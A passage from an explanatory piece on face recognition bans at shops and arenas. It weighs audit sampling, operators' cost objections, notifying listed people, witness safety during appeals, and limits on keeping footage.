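The evidence behind entries is easier to audit. If an inspector picks 300 entries at random from a large list and finds support for all of them, the inspector can be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 percent of the list lacks support. The inspector would have to watch the footage and not just read the forms, because a form can be complete and still describe an innocent customer.

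### Operators' objections

Shops and arenas object that all this would cost too much. Small businesses have opposed the New York City bill because they see scanning as a way to prevent crime, according to ABC7 New York's *Rally held outside Madison Square Garden over use of face recognition technology* (2026). Checking the invented arena's 1,200 entries at 20 minutes each would take one person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Appeals from 5 percent of the people listed, at two hours each, would add 120 hours. An arena could afford this, but a corner shop would need its supplier to do most of the work. The cost also gives arenas and shops a reason not to enrol people on weak evidence.

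Notifying a listed person is sometimes impossible, for example when a supermarket enrols an unknown shoplifter from its own cameras and has no name or address to write to. The first time staff stop the person, they could hand over a card with a reference number and the grounds for the entry. This would come too late to prevent the first confrontation, but it would spare the customer having to work out which company to ask.

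Safety is the more serious objection. A violent man who receives full reasons may work out which cashier reported him, and he can return if an appeal suspends his ban. The notice could therefore give the date, place and alleged conduct without naming the witness. Bans for violence could stay in force during an appeal, as long as someone decides it within days. Neither concern applies to a lawyer whose firm is suing the arena, or to the man with the "Ban Dolan" T-shirt.

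Face recognition software can enforce a stranger's accusation for years at every entrance, while a guard who remembers a face can usually say why, and forgets most faces in time. An MSG spokesperson nevertheless likened the two when answering the city bill's supporters, saying that people have always recognised each other's faces and "we just do it electronically".

Keeping evidence also conflicts with privacy. To prove an entry is right, a shop has to store footage it would otherwise delete, and the footage may show other customers. The shop could keep only the clip of the incident and the matching till record, blur everyone else, and delete both when the entry expires.
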